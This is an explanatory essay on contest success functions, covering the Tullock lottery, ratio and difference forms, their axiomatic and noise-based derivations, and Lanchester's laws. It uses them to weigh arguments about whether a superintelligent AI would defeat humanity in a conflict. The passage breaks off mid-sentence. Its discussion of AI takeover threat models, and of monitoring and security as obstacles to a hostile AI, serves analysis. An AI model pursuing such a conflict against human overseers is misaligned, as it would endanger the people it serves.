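# Contest success functions and how capability ratios translate into victory odds

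## What is a contest success function?

A contest success function is a formula that gives each side's probability of winning a contest from what all the sides bring to it. Economists wrote the first ones to study lobbying and advertising, and have since applied them to wars, lawsuits, elections, patent races and sport. In all of these, a common question is how likely a side is to win if it is far more capable than its opponent. People who write about artificial intelligence now disagree about this question. Some think a machine much smarter than any human would almost certainly defeat humanity, while others think superior intelligence would make victory much less certain than that. They disagree partly about how capable machines will become, and partly about how much a given advantage would improve the odds of winning this kind of contest. Contest success functions can help with the second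 disagreement.

### A lottery with two players

The simplest contest success function, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, works like a raffle. Two players, called Alan and Bob in the classroom exercises in *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010), want the same prize. Each buys tickets, and one ticket drawn at random wins. If Alan buys three tickets and Bob buys one, Alan holds three of the four tickets and has a 75% chance of winning.

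The tickets are the inputs, the general word for whatever a side brings to a contest, such as troops, money, computing power or effort. Alan's input divided by Bob's is the capability ratio, here 3. The odds are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, so Alan's odds are 0.75 divided by 0.25, which is also 3. In this lottery the odds always equal the capability ratio. With x tickets for Alan and y for Bob, the formula is:

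Alan's probability of winning = x / (x + y)

Alan has about a 91% chance of winning if he holds ten tickets to Bob's one, and holding a hundred to Bob's one raises that only to 99%. Bob keeps some chance as long as he holds a ticket, however many Alan buys.

A side's input is harder to define in most contests than in a raffle, where it is the number of tickets held. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, treat a side's input as something produced from other inputs. A sports team's effort depends on its players and on the coaches and managers who develop and combine them, and an army's battlefield capacity comes from labour and arms that somebody first had to produce. Anyone who calls one side ten times as capable as another therefore needs to specify what it has ten times as much of.

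### Conditions that any such function must meet

The lottery is one of many formulas, and Jia and colleagues set out the properties they share. Each side's probability of winning lies between 0 and 1, and the probabilities sum to 1, so somebody always wins (contests that can end in a draw need an amended formula). When a side adds input, its own probability rises unless it is already 1, and its rival's falls unless it is already 0. Jia and colleagues compare these formulas with the production functions of ordinary economics, which relate a factory's labour and machines to its output. In a contest, the output is a probability and the sides' inputs work against each other.

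If neither side commits any resources, the lottery formula divides zero by zero, so the usual convention is to give each side an even chance.

*Success in contests*, a more recent theoretical paper, states the conditions a little more loosely. More input must never lower a side's chance of winning, but it need not always raise it. The two sides must have equal chances when their inputs are equal, and the probability may jump as soon as one side puts in more. These conditions allow the all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and the highest bidder wins for certain. In such an auction, Alan would win every time with three tickets to Bob's one, instead of three times in four, and he would also win every time with 101 tickets to Bob's 100.

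The lottery and the all-pay auction are both contest success functions, but a small lead only slightly improves the odds in a lottery, while it guarantees victory in an all-pay auction. Both are allowed because the conditions for a contest success function specify the direction of an advantage's effect but not its strength. Economists model cases between the two with formulas that include an extra parameter, decisiveness, which sets how strongly an advantage in inputs affects the odds.

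### A chance of the whole prize, or a share of it

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, interprets the formula's output as either the probability of victory in an all-or-nothing contest or the proportion of the prize that each party takes. The first interpretation suits two candidates for one office, which they cannot divide, and the second suits two firms that advertise against each other and may end up dividing a market.

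For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the function gives a side's probability of winning the prize or its share of the prize. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* (2007) allows both readings and assumes that the parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average return. A risk-neutral party values a 75% chance of $100 the same as a certain $75, so the same equations apply to both readings. The difference also matters less over a long series of small contests, because a side that wins three quarters of them ends up with about three quarters of what was at stake.

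When a single contest decides everything, a country with a 25% chance of keeping its independence is in a very different position from one that is sure to keep a quarter of its territory. Most of the argument about AI concerns this all-or-nothing case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build such a system with anything like present methods. Division is at least conceivable at lower levels of capability. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us*, part of an introduction for general readers, supposes that an AI roughly as strong as humanity might make deals or trade, and that only a much stronger one would try to seize control.

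### Fixed inputs and chosen inputs

So far, Alan and Bob have each held a fixed number of tickets. That suits some contests, such as a battle between two armies already in the field or a chess game between players whose skill is already set. In many others, each side decides how much effort to put in while watching what the other side does. Corchón's survey defines a party's payoff as its probability of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of its effort. Since that probability depends on everyone's effort, the contest becomes a game in the technical sense, in which each player's best choice depends on the choices of the rest.

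Suppose the prize is worth $100, each ticket costs $1, and Bob has bought 25. If Alan also buys 25, he has an even chance of winning, worth $50 on average, so his expected profit is $25. Buying 30 tickets would raise his chance to 54.5% but reduce his expected profit to $24.55. With 20 tickets, his expected profit would be $24.44. Alan's best reply to Bob is 25 tickets, and because the two players are in the same position, 25 is also Bob's best reply to Alan. A pair of choices is called an equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing only their own.

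We can derive the 25 with calculus. When Alan holds A tickets and Bob holds B, a small increase in Alan's spending raises his expected prize by 100 × B / (A + B)² dollars per extra dollar spent. At 25 tickets each, this is $1, the price of a ticket. At 40 each, it is about 63 cents, so each player would do better to buy fewer.

An equilibrium may not be good for anyone. If Alan and Bob agreed to buy one ticket each, they would still have equal chances of winning, and each would make an average profit of $49. But each could gain by breaking the agreement. If Bob bought one ticket, Alan could buy nine, win 90% of the time and make an average profit of $81.

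When each side chooses its inputs, the probability of winning depends on what each commits rather than what it possesses. A rich side may commit little if it does not much want the prize.

### Where the idea came from

The lottery entered economics through research on the waste caused by monopolies and tariffs. In the 1950s the economist Arnold Harberger estimated that monopoly cost the United States about 0.1% of gross national product, according to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*. Other studies of monopolies and tariffs also found very small losses. In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted in 2008), Tullock began from these results and from a colleague's worry that somebody would soon conclude that economics no longer mattered. He answered that the studies had left out the money and effort that people spend to obtain a monopoly or a protective tariff, and that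 others spend to stop them, much as thieves buy tools and householders buy locks. All of that spending can be waste, even if the monopoly itself only transfers money from some people to others.

Economists later called this activity rent-seeking. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* calls that "an awful name, but we are probably stuck with it". To economists, "rent" means income beyond what it takes to get something produced.

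Calculating how much people would waste in this way requires a rule that connects spending with winning. In *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted in 2008), Tullock disputed his colleagues' assumption that competitors would together spend the full value of the prize. In the equilibrium above, Alan and Bob together spend $50 on a prize of $100.

Similar formulas already existed elsewhere. Jia and colleagues point to an advertising game that Friedman analysed in 1958 and to Luce's 1959 work on how individuals choose among options. In 1989, Hirshleifer argued that economists had been studying a small part of a much larger subject that included military combat, election campaigns, strikes, lawsuits and sibling rivalry. He also pointed out that Tullock's formula, which depends on the ratio of the inputs, is related to an equally interesting one that depends on the difference between them.

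The phrase "contest success function" appears in Hirshleifer's article. Stergios Skaperdas, another early user, says in the 2013 paper that he is no longer sure why he adopted it, and he and his co-authors prefer "contest function".

### The grandmaster argument

The best-known argument that AI would win a conflict with humanity uses an analogy with chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave a version of it in a 2023 talk. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he could not predict exactly how such a conflict would go, just as he could not predict exactly how a listener would lose to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Anyone who could foresee Stockfish's moves could play as well as Stockfish, but predicting that it would win doesn't require foreseeing them. AISafety.info makes the same point using the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. It also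 argues that chimpanzees, which are physically stronger than humans, would lose a war against them even with equal numbers.

People who hold this view are very confident in it. Chapter 6 of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is titled "We'd Lose" (*Resources for Chapter 6*, online). Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He quotes its comparison of humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern military, and reports that Yudkowsky once put a newspaper columnist's chance of dying at the hands of AI at 99.5%. The remaining 0.5% has to cover every way the columnist could avoid that death, including nobody building the system or the system turning out friendly. If the death were to come through a conflict that AI wins, AI's odds in that conflict would therefore have to be about 200 to 1 or better.

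Chess does produce odds of that order. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the program an Elo rating of 3700, against a human record of 2882. Elo measures playing strength, and a 400-point gap corresponds to expected odds of 10 to 1, so the 818-point gap here means odds of a little over 100 to 1. MIRI also cites Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

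Skill decides nearly everything in chess, because both players start with the same pieces, see the whole board, and roll no dice. It matters less in some other games. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a post about playing Stockfish with extra pieces, observes that anybody can hold any AI to a draw at tic-tac-toe. The gap in intelligence may be enormous, but past a low threshold more intelligence doesn't help, because the game has so few possible moves. AISafety.info accepts this kind of limit. Its argument depends on a large and complex space of strategies, and it considers the real world "plenty complex".

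It isn't obvious that complexity helps the smarter side. The reader who brought up tic-tac-toe thinks it does, and compares humans in the real world to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and keeps forgetting the rules. Another commenter argues nearly the opposite, since even a much cleverer person could not predict the weather a year ahead. When events are that uncertain, intelligence may help only on average over a long period, and a struggle for world domination might happen only once.

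Barak and Edelman developed the second view at length in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They expect diminishing returns to intelligence in long-range strategy, because large systems full of people become unpredictable beyond some horizon, even to a very capable planner. This unpredictability would reduce decisiveness, the effect of a given advantage on the outcome. They also argue that humans would have AI tools of their own, which would shrink the advantage itself. A person could accept either objection without the other. Kraus mostly relies on the second when he suggests that a hostile system might have to overcome tighter security, constant monitoring and billions of other AI agents as well as billions of humans.

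Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion whom IBM's Deep Blue defeated in the 1990s, makes a simpler complaint in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI* (2026), that predictions of the end of the world are "light on specifics". People who make the grandmaster argument can fairly reply that nobody needs to know Stockfish's moves to bet on Stockfish. But that bet relies on a long record of chess games, which shows how reliably the stronger player wins. No such record exists for a war between humanity and a superintelligence, so we need some other argument for how decisive an advantage in capability would be.

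Low decisiveness would not by itself make humanity safe, because a large enough gap in inputs can still make the stronger side almost certain to win. Even under Tullock's lottery, a side with a thousand times its rival's input loses only about once in a thousand contests.

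## How do the ratio and difference forms treat a large advantage?

Economists use two main forms of contest success function to model how decisive an advantage is. In the ratio form, the odds depend on how many times larger one side's input is, while in the difference form they depend on how many units larger it is. The two forms give similar odds when the sides are nearly equal, but they can give very different odds when one side is far ahead.

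### The ratio form

If Alan's input is x and Bob's is y, the ratio form is:

Alan's probability of winning = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here m is decisiveness, a positive number, and x^m means x raised to the power m. Dividing Alan's probability by Bob's gives a shorter version:

Alan's odds = (x / y)^m

When m is 1, this is the lottery, and Alan's odds are 3 to 1 if he puts in three times as much as Bob. The same advantage gives him odds of 9 to 1 when m is 2 and about 1.7 to 1 when m is 0.5. Hirshleifer calls m the "mass effect parameter".

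| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a 2:1 advantage | Chance of winning with a 10:1 advantage | Ratio needed for a 99% chance | Ratio needed for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% | 9,801 | 998,001 |
| 1 | 67% | 91% | 99 | 999 |
| 2 | 80% | 99% | 9.95 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 94% | 99.99% | 3.15 | 5.62 |

A side with ten times its rival's input may therefore lose about one contest in four, or one in ten thousand, depending on m. The last two columns are even more sensitive to m, because halving m squares the ratio a side needs for a given chance of winning. For example, the required ratio rises from 99 in the second row to 9,801 in the first.

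No finite ratio makes victory certain in this formula, as long as the weaker side has some input. Victory becomes certain only in the limit as m grows without bound, when the ratio form turns into the all-pay auction and the larger input always wins. Hirshleifer puts the Lanchester equations in this category. The equations, which date from the First World War, model how two armies wear each other down, and the larger force, adjusted for fighting effectiveness, always wins. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, considers that comparison potentially misleading. The equations approximate an underlying random process, and do so well only when the armies are large and not closely matched, so a real battle of this kind between near equals would still involve luck.

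The ratio form is convenient because units don't matter. Two armies have the same capability ratio whether a historian counts soldiers or battalions, so m stays the same too.

### The difference form

Hirshleifer's alternative is a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for probabilities:

Alan's probability of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

The number e is about 2.718, and k is decisiveness. In terms of odds:

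Alan's odds = e^(k(x − y))

Each unit that Alan adds to his lead multiplies his odds by the same factor. With k at 0.04, that factor is about 1.04, and a little over 17 extra units double his odds. The next table compares results for this value of k with those of the plain lottery.

| Alan's input | Bob's input | Ratio | Lead | Alan's chance, difference form (k = 0.04) | Alan's chance, ratio form (m = 1) |
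|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 60% | 67% |
| 110 | 100 | 1.1 | 10 | 60% | 52% |
| 200 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 98% | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 59% | 91% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 97% | 91% |

In the difference form, Alan wins 60% of the time when he brings 20 against Bob's 10 and 98% of the time when he brings 200 against 100, although he has twice Bob's input in both cases. Knowing that one side is ten times as capable as another therefore doesn't give you a probability unless you also know how large the inputs are. The value of k also depends on the units, so someone who switches from counting individual soldiers to counting them in hundreds has to multiply k by 100 to get the same predictions.

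Hirshleifer later objected to this formula himself. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2015), in *An Axiomatization of Difference-Form Contest Success Functions*, quote his example from 2000, in which the formula gives a force of 1,000 against 999 the same odds as 3 soldiers against 2. He wrote that any reasonable allowance for chance would give the smaller army a better prospect in the larger battle.

The ratio form gives 2,000 fighters against 1,000 the same chance of winning as two against one, which Hwang questions. One possible reason for doubt is that fighting effectiveness may grow faster than numbers do. Another is that luck tends to average out in larger battles. Two men can easily lose to one because a rifle jams, but a thousand independent accidents of that kind would hit both armies and mostly cancel out.

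### A side that commits nothing

In the ratio form, a side that commits nothing is certain to lose to an opponent that commits anything, but in the difference form it still has some chance of winning. With k at 0.04, it wins 40% of the time against an input of 10 and 1.8% of the time against an input of 100.

Hirshleifer thinks this is often realistic. A nation that surrenders to an aggressor it cannot appease may still expect to keep something, because the victor has to spend money and effort finding and extracting the spoils. This argument is good when the formula describes shares of a prize, but weaker for an all-or-nothing contest, where a side that does nothing can win only if its opponent fails on its own. How the formula treats zero input also affects whether peace or submission can be an equilibrium when the sides choose their own inputs.

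### Where extra input starts to count for less

Suppose Bob has 100 soldiers and Alan adds soldiers one at a time, starting from none. At first, each new soldier may raise Alan's chance of winning by more than the one before. Beyond some number, called the inflection point, each new soldier raises it by less than the one before.

The difference form always has its inflection point at equal inputs. One more soldier raises Alan's chance of winning by approximately k × p × (1 − p), where p is his current chance, and this product is largest when p is one half. With k at 0.04, an extra soldier adds one percentage point at 100 against 100, but only about 0.07 of a point at 200 against 100, where Alan already wins 98% of the time.

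In the ratio form, any inflection point comes before the two sides are equal. If m is 1 or less, there are no increasing returns, and Alan's first soldier is his most valuable. For larger m, Hirshleifer calculated that the inflection point is where Alan's chance of winning is (m − 1) / 2m. Against Bob's 100 soldiers, Alan reaches it with 58 soldiers when m is 2, 88 when m is 4 and 98 when m is 10.

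Hirshleifer counts this against the ratio form in military settings. He quotes the saying that "God is on the side of the larger battalions", and argues that an army gains enormously when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. His evidence is a set of curves that Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, drew from battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. The curves generally bend close to equality, and Dupuy attributes the small remaining displacement to the greater effectiveness of German units. This evidence doesn't rule out the ratio form, though, because that form also bends close to equality when m is high.

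The problem is not limited to Tullock's formula. In *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, Ewerhart (2021) proves that no smooth formula that depends only on the ratio and treats the two sides alike can have its inflection point exactly at equal forces. In such a formula, a 1% increase in Alan's army helps him most when the armies are equal. But because one soldier is a smaller percentage of a larger army, the value of one extra soldier has already begun to fall by the time Alan's army grows to equal his opponent's. A formula whose odds don't depend on the units must therefore either give up Hirshleifer's inflection point or have a kink. Ewerhart reports that Alcalde and Dahm constructed a formula with a kink in 2007.

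### Which form for which battlefield

Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to suit nearly ideal conditions for fighting, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. A weaker army then has nowhere to hide, and the stronger one can press its advantage to the end. He prefers the difference form where there are refuges, information is poor, or the winning side gets tired or distracted. He says the same distinction applies to lawsuits and political campaigns.

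These are judgments about plausibility, which his paper doesn't test against outcomes. They also mostly concern whether a beaten side loses everything, not how likely it is to win. The difference form gives a weak side a good chance only when the gap is modest in absolute terms. With k at 0.04, a side with 100 units against 1,000 has a chance of about one in four quadrillion, compared with one in eleven in the lottery. So humans couldn't count on better odds against a powerful AI just because the real world, with its many refuges and poor information, resembles Hirshleifer's second kind of battlefield.

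### Logarithms, chess ratings and units

The two forms are more closely related than they look. If we feed the difference form the logarithms of the inputs instead of the inputs themselves, we get:

e^(k(ln x − ln y)) = (x / y)^k

This is the ratio form with m equal to k. Jia and colleagues make the same point in their survey.

Elo ratings use this identity. The expected odds between two chess players are 10 raised to the power of their rating gap divided by 400, which is the difference form with ratings as inputs and k at about 0.0058. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, is the ratio form with m equal to 1. It gives each player a positive strength and sets the odds equal to the ratio of the strengths. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a Bradley-Terry strength, plus a constant, so a player rated 400 points above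 another is ten times as strong.

Statisticians work out the strengths here from the results of games, so "ten times as strong" just restates the expected odds. It doesn't mean that the player has ten times as much memory, training or computing power, and we can't infer from it how much those things contribute to winning.

The choice between the forms is thus partly a choice of units, and Hwang suggests treating it as a search for the right measure of effort. When the input has natural units, such as soldiers or dollars, the two forms still make different predictions, which can be tested against data.

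### A formula that contains both

Hwang combines the two in an "integrated form" with one more parameter, ρ (the Greek letter rho):

Alan's odds = e^(k(x^(1−ρ) − y^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ))

When ρ is 0, this is exactly the difference form. As ρ approaches 1, it approaches the ratio form with m equal to k.

To see what ρ measures, suppose that Alan's army is twice the size of Bob's and Bob recruits one more soldier. To keep his chance of winning the same, Alan must recruit one soldier in the difference form, which restores his lead, or two in the ratio form, which restores his two-to-one advantage. In the integrated form he must recruit 2^ρ, which is about 1.4 when ρ is 0.5. Hwang calls ρ the "elasticity of augmentation".

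An intermediate value deals with both of the awkward comparisons above. Here are Alan's chances with decisiveness set to 1 in every column:

| Alan against Bob | Difference form (ρ = 0) | Integrated form (ρ = 0.5) | Ratio form (ρ → 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 73% | 70% | 67% |
| 1,001 against 1,000 | 73% | 51% | 50.02% |
| 2,000 against 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 67% |

In the middle column, one extra soldier hardly matters in a large battle, and a two-to-one advantage counts for more when the armies are large.

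Hwang also lets ρ exceed 1, in which case Alan's chance levels off below certainty, however much input he adds. If ρ is 2, k is 1 and Bob has one unit, Alan's chance can't exceed 73%. Hwang estimated ρ at 1.13 from 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe. Leaving aside the adjustments for particular armies and wars, that curve would level off at about 99.5% against an army of 21,000, roughly the average in the data. But the standard error was 0.22, so the estimate is too imprecise to establish whether there was a ceiling.

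### Formulas in which a large enough lead is certain to win

Other contest success functions make victory certain at a finite advantage. In the simplest, which is linear, Alan's chance of winning is one half plus a constant times his lead, kept between 0 and 1. If the constant is 0.01, he is certain to win with a lead of 50 units. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages trace this version to Che and Gale's work in 2000. They would reserve the name "difference form" for this family and classify Hirshleifer's logistic curve with the ratio forms, though many economists keep the older usage. They also show that a function in this family can be independent of units if it uses the logarithms of the inputs. In their view, the complaint about 1,000 soldiers against 999 is about putting raw inputs into the formula.

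Beviá and Corchón proposed another solution in *Relative difference contest success function* (2015). In their formula, Alan's chance depends on his lead as a proportion of the total input, so doubling both inputs changes nothing. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages derive a version that covers part of this family. For two sides it comes to:

Alan's probability of winning = 1/2 + (δ + 1/2) × (X − Y) / (X + Y)

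The result again has a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. X and Y are the sides' impacts, meaning their inputs adjusted for effectiveness, such as x^m and y^m. The parameter δ (delta) lies between 0 and 1. When δ is 0, the formula reduces to the ratio form, and no finite advantage guarantees victory. When δ is higher, the weaker side has no chance once X / Y reaches (1 + δ) / δ. If δ is 0.5, a side with twice its rival's impact wins 83% of the time, and a side with three times as much always wins. If δ is 0.1, a side needs eleven times its rival's impact to be certain of winning.

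*How does size matter for military success?* (Mildenberger and Pietri, 2018) found that this form predicted the outcomes of 19,229 battles in a virtual world better than the other main forms did. That fit doesn't prove that victory is certain beyond a given ratio, since a single upset past that ratio would contradict the formula taken literally.

The table below compares the two forms by the chance they give Bob, the weaker side, of winning. Bob always has 100 units. In every row, the parameters are set so that one extra unit raises Alan's chance of winning by one percentage point when the sides are equal.

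| Formula | Alan has 110 | Alan has 150 | Alan has 200 | Alan has 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form (m = 4) | 40.6% | 16.5% | 5.9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Integrated form (ρ = 0.5, k = 0.4) | 40.4% | 14.2% | 3.5% | 1 in 33 million |
| Difference form (k = 0.04) | 40.1% | 11.9% | 1.8% | 1 in 4 quadrillion |
| Relative-difference form (δ = 0.5, m = 2) | 40.5% | 11.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line (constant = 0.01) | 40.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

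With 110 units against 100, the five formulas give results within one percentage point of each other, and telling them apart would take a very large number of battles. With 1,000 against 100, Bob's chance ranges from one in ten thousand to zero. We can therefore learn little about what happens at ten to one from records of fairly even contests, even if those records let us estimate decisiveness near equality quite precisely. To choose among the figures in the last column, we would need either results from very unequal contests or a theoretical reason to prefer one formula.

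## Why would the odds of winning follow such formulas?

Economists have derived the ratio and difference forms from general principles, from assumptions about luck, and from simple models of how a contest unfolds. These derivations could help us choose which formula to use for very unequal contests.

### Skaperdas's axioms

In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) listed properties that a contest might reasonably have and worked out which formulas satisfy them. The key property is independence from irrelevant alternatives. Suppose Carol joins the raffle and buys four tickets, against Alan's three and Bob's one. Alan's chance of winning falls from 75% to 37.5% and Bob's from 25% to 12.5%, but Alan is still three times as likely to win as Bob, and would be however many tickets Carol bought.

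Rai and Sarin (2007) separate two requirements in *Generalized Contest Success Functions*. Consistency means that Alan's chance against Bob alone equals his chance of winning a three-way contest with Bob and Carol, given that either he or Bob wins it. Independence adds that this chance must not depend on Carol's input. A raffle meets both requirements, but a war might not. If Carol's army attacks Alan's first, enlarging her army improves Bob's chances relative to Alan's.

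When the requirements hold, a single number can describe each contestant's strength. If Carol, with some fixed input, is the yardstick, everyone else's strength is their odds against her. If Alan's odds against Carol are 6 to 1 and Bob's are 2 to 1, then Alan's odds against Bob must be 3 to 1. Rai and Sarin prove that any formula that meets these requirements, and in which more input always helps, gives each contestant a chance of winning equal to their own strength divided by the total strength of all contestants. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If Alan's odds against Bob were instead 10 to 1, and Bob's against Carol were also 10 to 1, Alan's odds against Carol would be 100 to 1.

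This still leaves open how strength depends on input. Skaperdas also assumes anonymity, which means that contestants with equal inputs have equal chances, so the same rule converts everyone's input into strength. One further axiom then settles the form of that rule:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every input by the same factor leaves all the chances unchanged. Doubling an input must then have the same effect on strength whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000. If doubling the input quadruples strength, quadrupling the input must multiply strength by 16, so strength is the square of the input. In general it is x^m, which gives the ratio form.
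- Translation invariance: adding the same amount to every input leaves all the chances unchanged. Each extra unit must then multiply strength by the same factor, e^k, which gives the difference form.

A working paper, *New contest success functions* (2014), derives a whole family of formulas from mixtures of these two invariances.

The axioms don't determine m or k. They also rely on third parties more than one might expect in a theory of two-sided conflict. With only two sides, scale invariance allows any formula that depends on the capability ratio, including the relative-difference form, in which a large enough advantage makes victory certain. With δ at 0.5 in that form, a side with twice its rival's impact has odds of 5 to 1. If Alan has twice Bob's impact and Bob has twice Carol's, multiplying the odds along the chain would give Alan odds of 25 to 1 against Carol. But the relative-difference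 form makes him certain to win, because he has four times her impact. Only the assumption that odds multiply along a chain excludes this result.

### What kind of luck produces each formula

Another way to derive the formulas is to assume that each side's performance is its input plus a random amount, called noise, and that the better performance wins. If Alan has the larger input, Bob wins only when his random amount exceeds Alan's by more than the gap between their inputs.

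Jia and colleagues review which kinds of noise lead to which formulas. Noise that follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, gives the probit, in which Alan's chance of winning follows the cumulative normal curve. Economists have used the probit to study competition for promotion within firms. Daniel McFadden, who studied how people choose among options, showed in 1974 that noise with an extreme value distribution gives the logistic curve, and therefore the difference form. This distribution looks like a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the lucky side. A wider spread of noise lowers decisiveness. With k at 0.04, the standard deviation of each side's performance is about 32 units.

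For the ratio form, the noise has to multiply the input instead of adding to it. Hao Jia derived this case in 2008 from the inverse exponential distribution, in which the probability that the random multiplier stays below z is:

e^(−α / z^m)

The constant α is the same for both sides, so it cancels out. Taking logarithms turns the multiplicative noise into additive extreme value noise, so this is McFadden's result with logarithms as the inputs.

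The plain lottery assumes that luck varies enormously. With m and α both equal to 1, the multiplier exceeds 10 about 10% of the time and 1,000 about once in a thousand times, which is roughly why a contestant with a thousandth of the opponent's input still wins about one contest in a thousand. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, remark that this noise has no mean or variance. That is true when m is 1 or less, but the noise has a mean when m exceeds 1 and a variance when m exceeds 2.

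### Tails and large advantages

The probabilities of extreme luck, which statisticians call the tails of the distribution, determine how much a huge advantage helps. The next table gives Bob's chance of winning when Alan leads by various amounts. In every row, the spread of the noise is such that one extra unit raises a side's chance of winning by one percentage point when the sides are equal.

| Noise in each side's performance | Lead of 10 | Lead of 50 | Lead of 100 | Lead of 200 | Lead of 900 |
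|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed (Cauchy distribution) | 40.3% | 18.0% | 9.8% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| Extreme value (logistic curve) | 40.1% | 11.9% | 1.8% | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 4 quadrillion |
| Normal (probit) | 40.1% | 10.5% | 0.6% | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 10^112 |
| Bounded (anywhere from −50 to +50, equally likely) | 40.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary luck can overcome a lead of 10, and all four kinds of noise give nearly the same result. When Bob is 200 behind, he needs a swing of more than 200, and how often that happens depends on the kind of noise. With extreme value noise, each extra unit of a large lead reduces Bob's chance by about 4%. With normal noise, the percentage reduction gets larger as the lead grows. With Cauchy noise, which produces enormous swings fairly often, doubling a large lead only halves Bob's chance.

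When noise is bounded, a large enough lead guarantees victory. Bob can gain at most 50 units from luck and Alan can lose at most 50, so Bob cannot win once he is 100 behind. The straight-line formula also comes from bounded noise. In that case, a single random swing, equally likely to fall anywhere between −50 and +50, shifts the gap between the sides, so a lead of 50 guarantees victory.

The tails of the noise distribution matter just as much when the noise multiplies the inputs. Suppose the logarithm of the noise is normally distributed, with a spread chosen so that the win probabilities match the lottery's when the sides are nearly equal. A side with twice its rival's input then wins 66.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% in the lottery. But a side with a thousand times its rival's input loses about once in 130,000 contests, compared with about once in 1,000 in the lottery.

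The standard formulas are popular in large part because they are convenient. Jia and colleagues think economists use the probit less mainly because they can't write it as a simple expression. That is a sensible reason to avoid it in a model, but it isn't evidence about how often extreme luck occurs in a real war.

### The best of many attempts

A better argument for extreme value noise is that it arises approximately when someone makes many attempts and only the best one counts. This holds if the quality of each attempt follows any of many common distributions, including the normal. Fu and Lu (2008), in *A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests*, use this to explain why the ratio form might suit so many different contests. For example, Olympic weightlifters are ranked by their best lifts, and an architect enters only the best of many ideas in a design competition.

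In the simplest case, Alan makes two attempts, Bob makes one, and the best attempt wins. The quality of each attempt is drawn independently from the same distribution, and there are no ties. Each attempt has a one in three chance of being the best. Two of them are Alan's, so he wins two times in three, and his odds are 2 to 1. With x attempts against y, the same reasoning gives Alan a chance of x / (x + y), which is the lottery formula. If x units of input produce x^m attempts, the result is the ratio form with decisiveness m.

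*Unifying Contests* (Fu and Lu, 2007), an earlier version of the paper, credits this result to Fullerton and McAfee and to Baye and Hoppe, who studied research tournaments in which firms run parallel experiments and submit their best outcome. Races to make a discovery work in a similar way. If Alan's laboratory is always twice as likely as Bob's to make the discovery in the next moment, it will win two-thirds of the time.

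Unlike the noise models above, this argument works for any continuous distribution of attempt quality, even a bounded one. Extra input gives Alan more attempts but not better ones, so Bob's only attempt can always turn out to be the best. The argument does require all attempts to be drawn independently from the same distribution. If Alan makes a thousand attempts that all depend on the same mistaken idea, they may help him little more than one would. If his attempts are independent but tend to be better than Bob's, his odds will exceed the ratio of his number of attempts to Bob's. Greater intelligence could plausibly mean more attempts, better attempts or less noise, and these affect the odds differently.

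More attempts can even be a disadvantage. If only each side's worst attempt counted, Alan would win only when Bob's single attempt was the worst of the three, which happens one time in three. Fu and Lu suggest that top-level chess is a contest of this general kind, because one bad mistake can lose the game despite many excellent moves.

Fu and Lu analyse a "weakest link" model in which the odds between two contestants still equal the capability ratio. This no longer holds when there is a third contestant. A side with twice the input of each of its two rivals wins 53% of the time, instead of the 50% that the lottery gives. They also show that with three or more contestants, only extreme value noise produces the ratio form, if every side's noise is independent and has the same distribution.

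### Lanchester's laws

Each side's losses in a battle weaken it for the rest of the fight, so a battle is more than a single comparison of performances. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, described this process in 1916. *Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, a set of university lecture notes, explains the two laws that came from his work.

The square law applies when every soldier can aim at any enemy. Let A and B be the numbers of soldiers that Alan and Bob have left, and let a and b be the rates at which one of Alan's soldiers and one of Bob's put enemies out of action. The armies shrink at these rates:

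dA/dt = −bB  and  dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so Alan wins if aA² is larger than bB² at the start. If the soldiers are equally effective, an army of 1,000 destroys an army of 500 and has 866 survivors. An army that faces three times its own number needs soldiers more than nine times as effective to win.

The lecture notes give the example of 1,000 rifles against 200 machine guns, each with 25 times the firepower of a rifle. The machine guns have five times the total firepower, but they must spread it over five times as many targets, so the two sides are equally matched.

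The linear law applies when soldiers fire into an area without seeing their targets, because a smaller army is then harder to hit:

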